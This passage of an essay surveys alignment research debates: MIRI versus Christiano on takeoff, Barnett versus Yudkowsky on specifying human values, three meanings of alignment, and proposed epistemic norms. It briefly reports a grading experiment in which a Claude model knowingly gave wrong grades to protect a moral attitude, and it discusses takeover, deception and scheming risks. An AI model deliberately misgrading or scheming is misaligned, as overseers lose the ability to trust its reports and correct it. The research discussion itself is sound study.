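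Which problems people consider hard depends partly on how they expect AI to develop. Soares thinks most research plans neglect the hard part, which he expects to come at a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't. Someone who expects gradual improvement has less reason to think that experiments on today's models miss the hard part.

A reader of Wentworth's post took the opposite view, that the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real machine-learning systems. Early researchers had relied on rough analogies with evolution and on simplifications such as an agent with unlimited computing power. Neural networks fitted neither, and even correct theorems about ideal agents were no use to developers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues similarly that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from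 experiments, so alignment progress probably will too. The essay is sceptical even of Christiano's later mathematical work. Relying on experiments is a sensible default, but experimenters improved neural networks by watching them fail, and they would learn less from a system that hid its failures.

Each side also gives psychological reasons for the other's choices. Wentworth says people flinch from hard problems, while his critic says theorists enjoyed speculating and didn't want to admit they had wasted years. Both may be right about some people, but neither explanation helps anyone decide which research would make AI safer.

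In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant explaining the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says the fastest route to general AI is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower programs, and that a system designed for safety from the beginning would look very different. MIRI's theoretical work was therefore partly a deliberate bet on a kind of system that others were unlikely to build first, rather than simply a failure to foresee machine learning.

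Ngo (2026), who formerly worked at OpenAI, gives a third verdict in *What just happened?*. He thinks events have proved Christiano right about the speed of takeoff, and right that it was possible to get close to general AI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. But he argues that the turn to practical work went badly, because researchers who joined AI companies in the name of safety helped create ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into the race to build more powerful AI. Christiano has argued that training with human feedback made little difference to ChatGPT's effect. Ngo doubts this, partly because people preferred the answers of a model trained that way to those of a model over a hundred times larger.

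Ngo still favours theoretical work on agents, as a way to align the neural networks that companies will build anyway. He thinks both MIRI and Christiano overlooked this use because they saw a theory of intelligence mainly as a way to build a safe AI from scratch. Thornley's training method, which began with a theorem about preferences, is an example of the kind of work Ngo has in mind.

### What the early writers said about human values

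Researchers can't agree on what to learn from a failed idea if they disagree about whether it failed. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models are evidence against some of what Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger had written about human values. His claim is about the problem of specifying a function that ranks outcomes roughly as people would. He expressly denies saying that these writers expected AI to be unable to understand human values, though people often read him that way. OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did what users meant and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. Barnett concluded that people would soon be able to use such a model as the function, by asking it whether an outcome was good.

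Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting the right thing into its preferences, and that the complexity of human values made this target more complicated and so easier to miss. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the machine but wouldn't solve its main problem. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was responding to.

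The early texts support Yudkowsky on what a machine would understand. Bensinger described a superintelligence that is stuck with its programmers' mistakes "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values". MIRI wrote in its 2017 technical agenda that it was not enough to build a system "intelligent enough to figure out the intended goals", because designers also had to make it pursue them. According to a comment under *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, written before modern language models, Yudkowsky's view was that an AI that puts everyone on a dopamine drip to make them happy will "understand perfectly well" that its programmers didn't want this, but won't care.

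Yudkowsky's own *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is a less clear case. It describes a wish to get your mother away from the centre of a burning building that could come true without her surviving. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all", and that its point is how much information human values contain. The essay fits that description, but it also makes stating a wish properly look very hard.

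Other texts are explicit that specifying values would be hard. The 2017 agenda called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions in a form a machine could read, and proposed that machines learn them from data instead. Soares expected that to be difficult too, and wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI. He said the critical work was "mostly in designing an effective value learning process" and in making sure that the system was correctly connected to the result.

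The early writers were also wrong about when machines would learn to use language. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has since accepted that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Barnett suspects that this is partly why they thought specifying values would be hard. If AI learned to understand people only just before it became superintelligent, nobody would have time to use that understanding.

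| Claim | Did the early writers make it? | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence would not understand human values | No, and several texts say the opposite | Neither side holds it |
| Machines would understand ordinary language only shortly before they matched people at nearly everything | Yes, in effect | Wrong by several years |
| People would find it hard to give a machine a usable standard for judging outcomes | Yes | Mostly wrong for ordinary requests, open for extreme ones |
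| People would find it hard to make a machine reliably act on that standard | Yes | Open |

The distinction between understanding a standard and acting on it has held up well. In Lynch and colleagues' grading experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 could evidently identify the right grade and often gave the wrong one. But it did so to protect a moral attitude it had probably learned from people, which makes it fairly different from the indifferent machine described in the early texts.

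### Is human-level judgement enough?

Barnett counts a solution as adequate if it judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. But he also describes the original problem as finding a function "that can be optimized safely", and this may require a much better judge. Suppose a model wrongly gives a perfect score to one terrible outcome in every million. Someone who asks it about ten plans has about a 0.00001 chance of meeting such an error. A machine that searches ten million outcomes for the highest score will almost certainly find at least one:

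1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995

Barnett replies that the 2007 essay required only the judgements "you would make", which an ordinary person's brain already contains. That is a fair reading. Whether such judgements are good enough in practice depends on how hard the AI searches for the highest score, and therefore on how closely it resembles a maximiser.

Commenters on Barnett's post also discussed Yudkowsky's point about information. One suggested that a program could now contain a very short instruction to ask GPT what is good. Another answered that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up would be just as short, and that nobody thinks this would solve alignment. Barnett's defenders replied that the person on the phone would know too little about the situation and think too slowly, whereas a language model's knowledge can be part of the system that acts.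 This is a real advantage, but something would still have to make the system follow the advice.

A further reply was that what matters is how easily training can find human values compared with other goals. Suppose every extra bit of information needed to specify a goal halves the chance that training produces it. If human values take 1,000 bits and a rival goal takes 990, the rival is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. A model that knows more about the world might need only 100 bits for human values and 90 for the rival, but the rival is still 1,024 times as likely. Knowing more helps only if it shortens the description of human values by more than the descriptions of rival goals, and nobody knows whether it does.

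### Telling a clarification from a retreat

Anyone whose prediction seems to fail can say that critics misunderstood it, and sometimes that is true. The best evidence of a misunderstanding is a text from before the result that already states the clarified version. Such texts clearly state the claim that an AI would understand people but not care. A writer's memory is much weaker evidence, even if it is accurate, because nobody else can examine it. Yudkowsky wished that someone had archived his old conversations so he could point to them.

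A fair clarification also has to fit the rest of what the writer said at the time. Yudkowsky wrote in his reply that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about an AI's preferences, not its predictions. That may be true, but it leaves out the separate task of specifying what the preferences should be, which Soares's talk treated as a large part of the problem.

How much researchers change their minds also shows how confident they were before. Suppose that in 2016 a researcher thought success required both a usable standard and a machine that acts on it, and gave these independent chances of 0.5 and 0.2. The chance of success was then 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. If a usable standard turns out to be available, that chance doubles to 0.20. For a researcher who had given the standard a 0.95 chance, it would rise only from 0.19 to 0.20. So anyone who says language models changed almost nothing implies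 they were already nearly sure of getting a usable standard, and the phrase "no easy task" doesn't suggest that.

Finally, the clarified claim should still rule something out, as Lakatos required. Barnett offered to bet that AI would soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. When another commenter asked how anyone could know that current models don't care about human preferences, someone replied that a complete simulation of a human brain would be enough to show real caring, which doesn't help to test a language model. It would be more useful to state in advance how often, and in which situations, a model that doesn't care would be expected to act against instructions it understands.

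By these checks, Yudkowsky's clarification is fair on whether an AI would understand human values. But Barnett is right that the early writers also expected specifying values to be a serious obstacle, and that language models have made it a smaller one.

### Three meanings of alignment

Part of the dispute comes from the word "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three meanings and argue that a change to an AI can be progress under one and harmful under another. Their main example is reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up.

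| Meaning | What it requires | Effect of fewer hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | The AI does what its developers and users want | Better |
| Social judiciousness | The AI, as people actually use it, doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends | Better, because it spreads less misinformation |
| Takeover avoidance | The AI doesn't steer the world towards outcomes people don't want | Possibly worse, because a more competent AI could deceive people more effectively |

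GPT-4's tendency to do what users meant was direct evidence of task reliability, but much weaker evidence about the risk of takeover, which was Yudkowsky's worry. If both sides had used separate terms for the two, they could have spent less time on what the other meant and more on how far evidence of reliability bears on that risk.

Jha and colleagues want researchers to say what they are trying to align, to what standard, and what substitute they actually measure. For example, researchers would write "preference alignment" when an experiment tests a current model's preferences. They also want conferences to have separate reviewers for the different kinds of work, and policymakers to specify which kind of alignment an audit should test, since a check for demographic bias reveals little about whether an AI could copy itself without permission.

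They accept that some methods serve more than one aim. Filtering training data, for example, may help with both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness with little loss of task reliability. But they think conflicts are common enough to matter. Their case is conceptual, and they propose experiments to measure how often reducing hallucinations also makes models better at scheming. Until someone runs these experiments, the size of the conflict is unknown. Separate reviewers would probably judge technical details better, but they could also widen the gap that Roytburg and Miller found between safety and ethics researchers.

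### Rules for making claims

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for the field, including openness about methods, independent checks and explicit accounts of uncertainty. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Because the sample is small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Only one person coded the papers.

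The requirements become stricter as more depends on a claim. Researchers doing early conceptual work need only label their conjectures, list their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Anyone who claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe needs an independent team to repeat the work or try to make the method fail. A claim used to justify releasing an AI or making a policy has to meet all eight principles, with documented exceptions for dangerous information.

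Even the lightest requirements would have made the early ideas easier to check. Yudkowsky could have published his 2008 posts on takeoff with a dated list of assumptions, such as that existing computers were powerful enough and that one project's improvements wouldn't help the others. An entry on when machines would understand English would have settled part of the argument with Barnett. Such a list takes little time to write, and readers can check it years later without reconstructing what the author meant.

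Navaie's scheme fits influential arguments less well. The stricter rules for claims that guide research agendas apply only to empirical claims, so a purely conceptual argument could guide a field for fifteen years under the lightest rules. If a government then based a policy on the argument, the strictest rules would apply, which require independent verification, but there would be no experiment to repeat. For an argument about machines that don't exist yet, the closest equivalent is probably to have people who reject its assumptions check each step, and to publish their objections with it.
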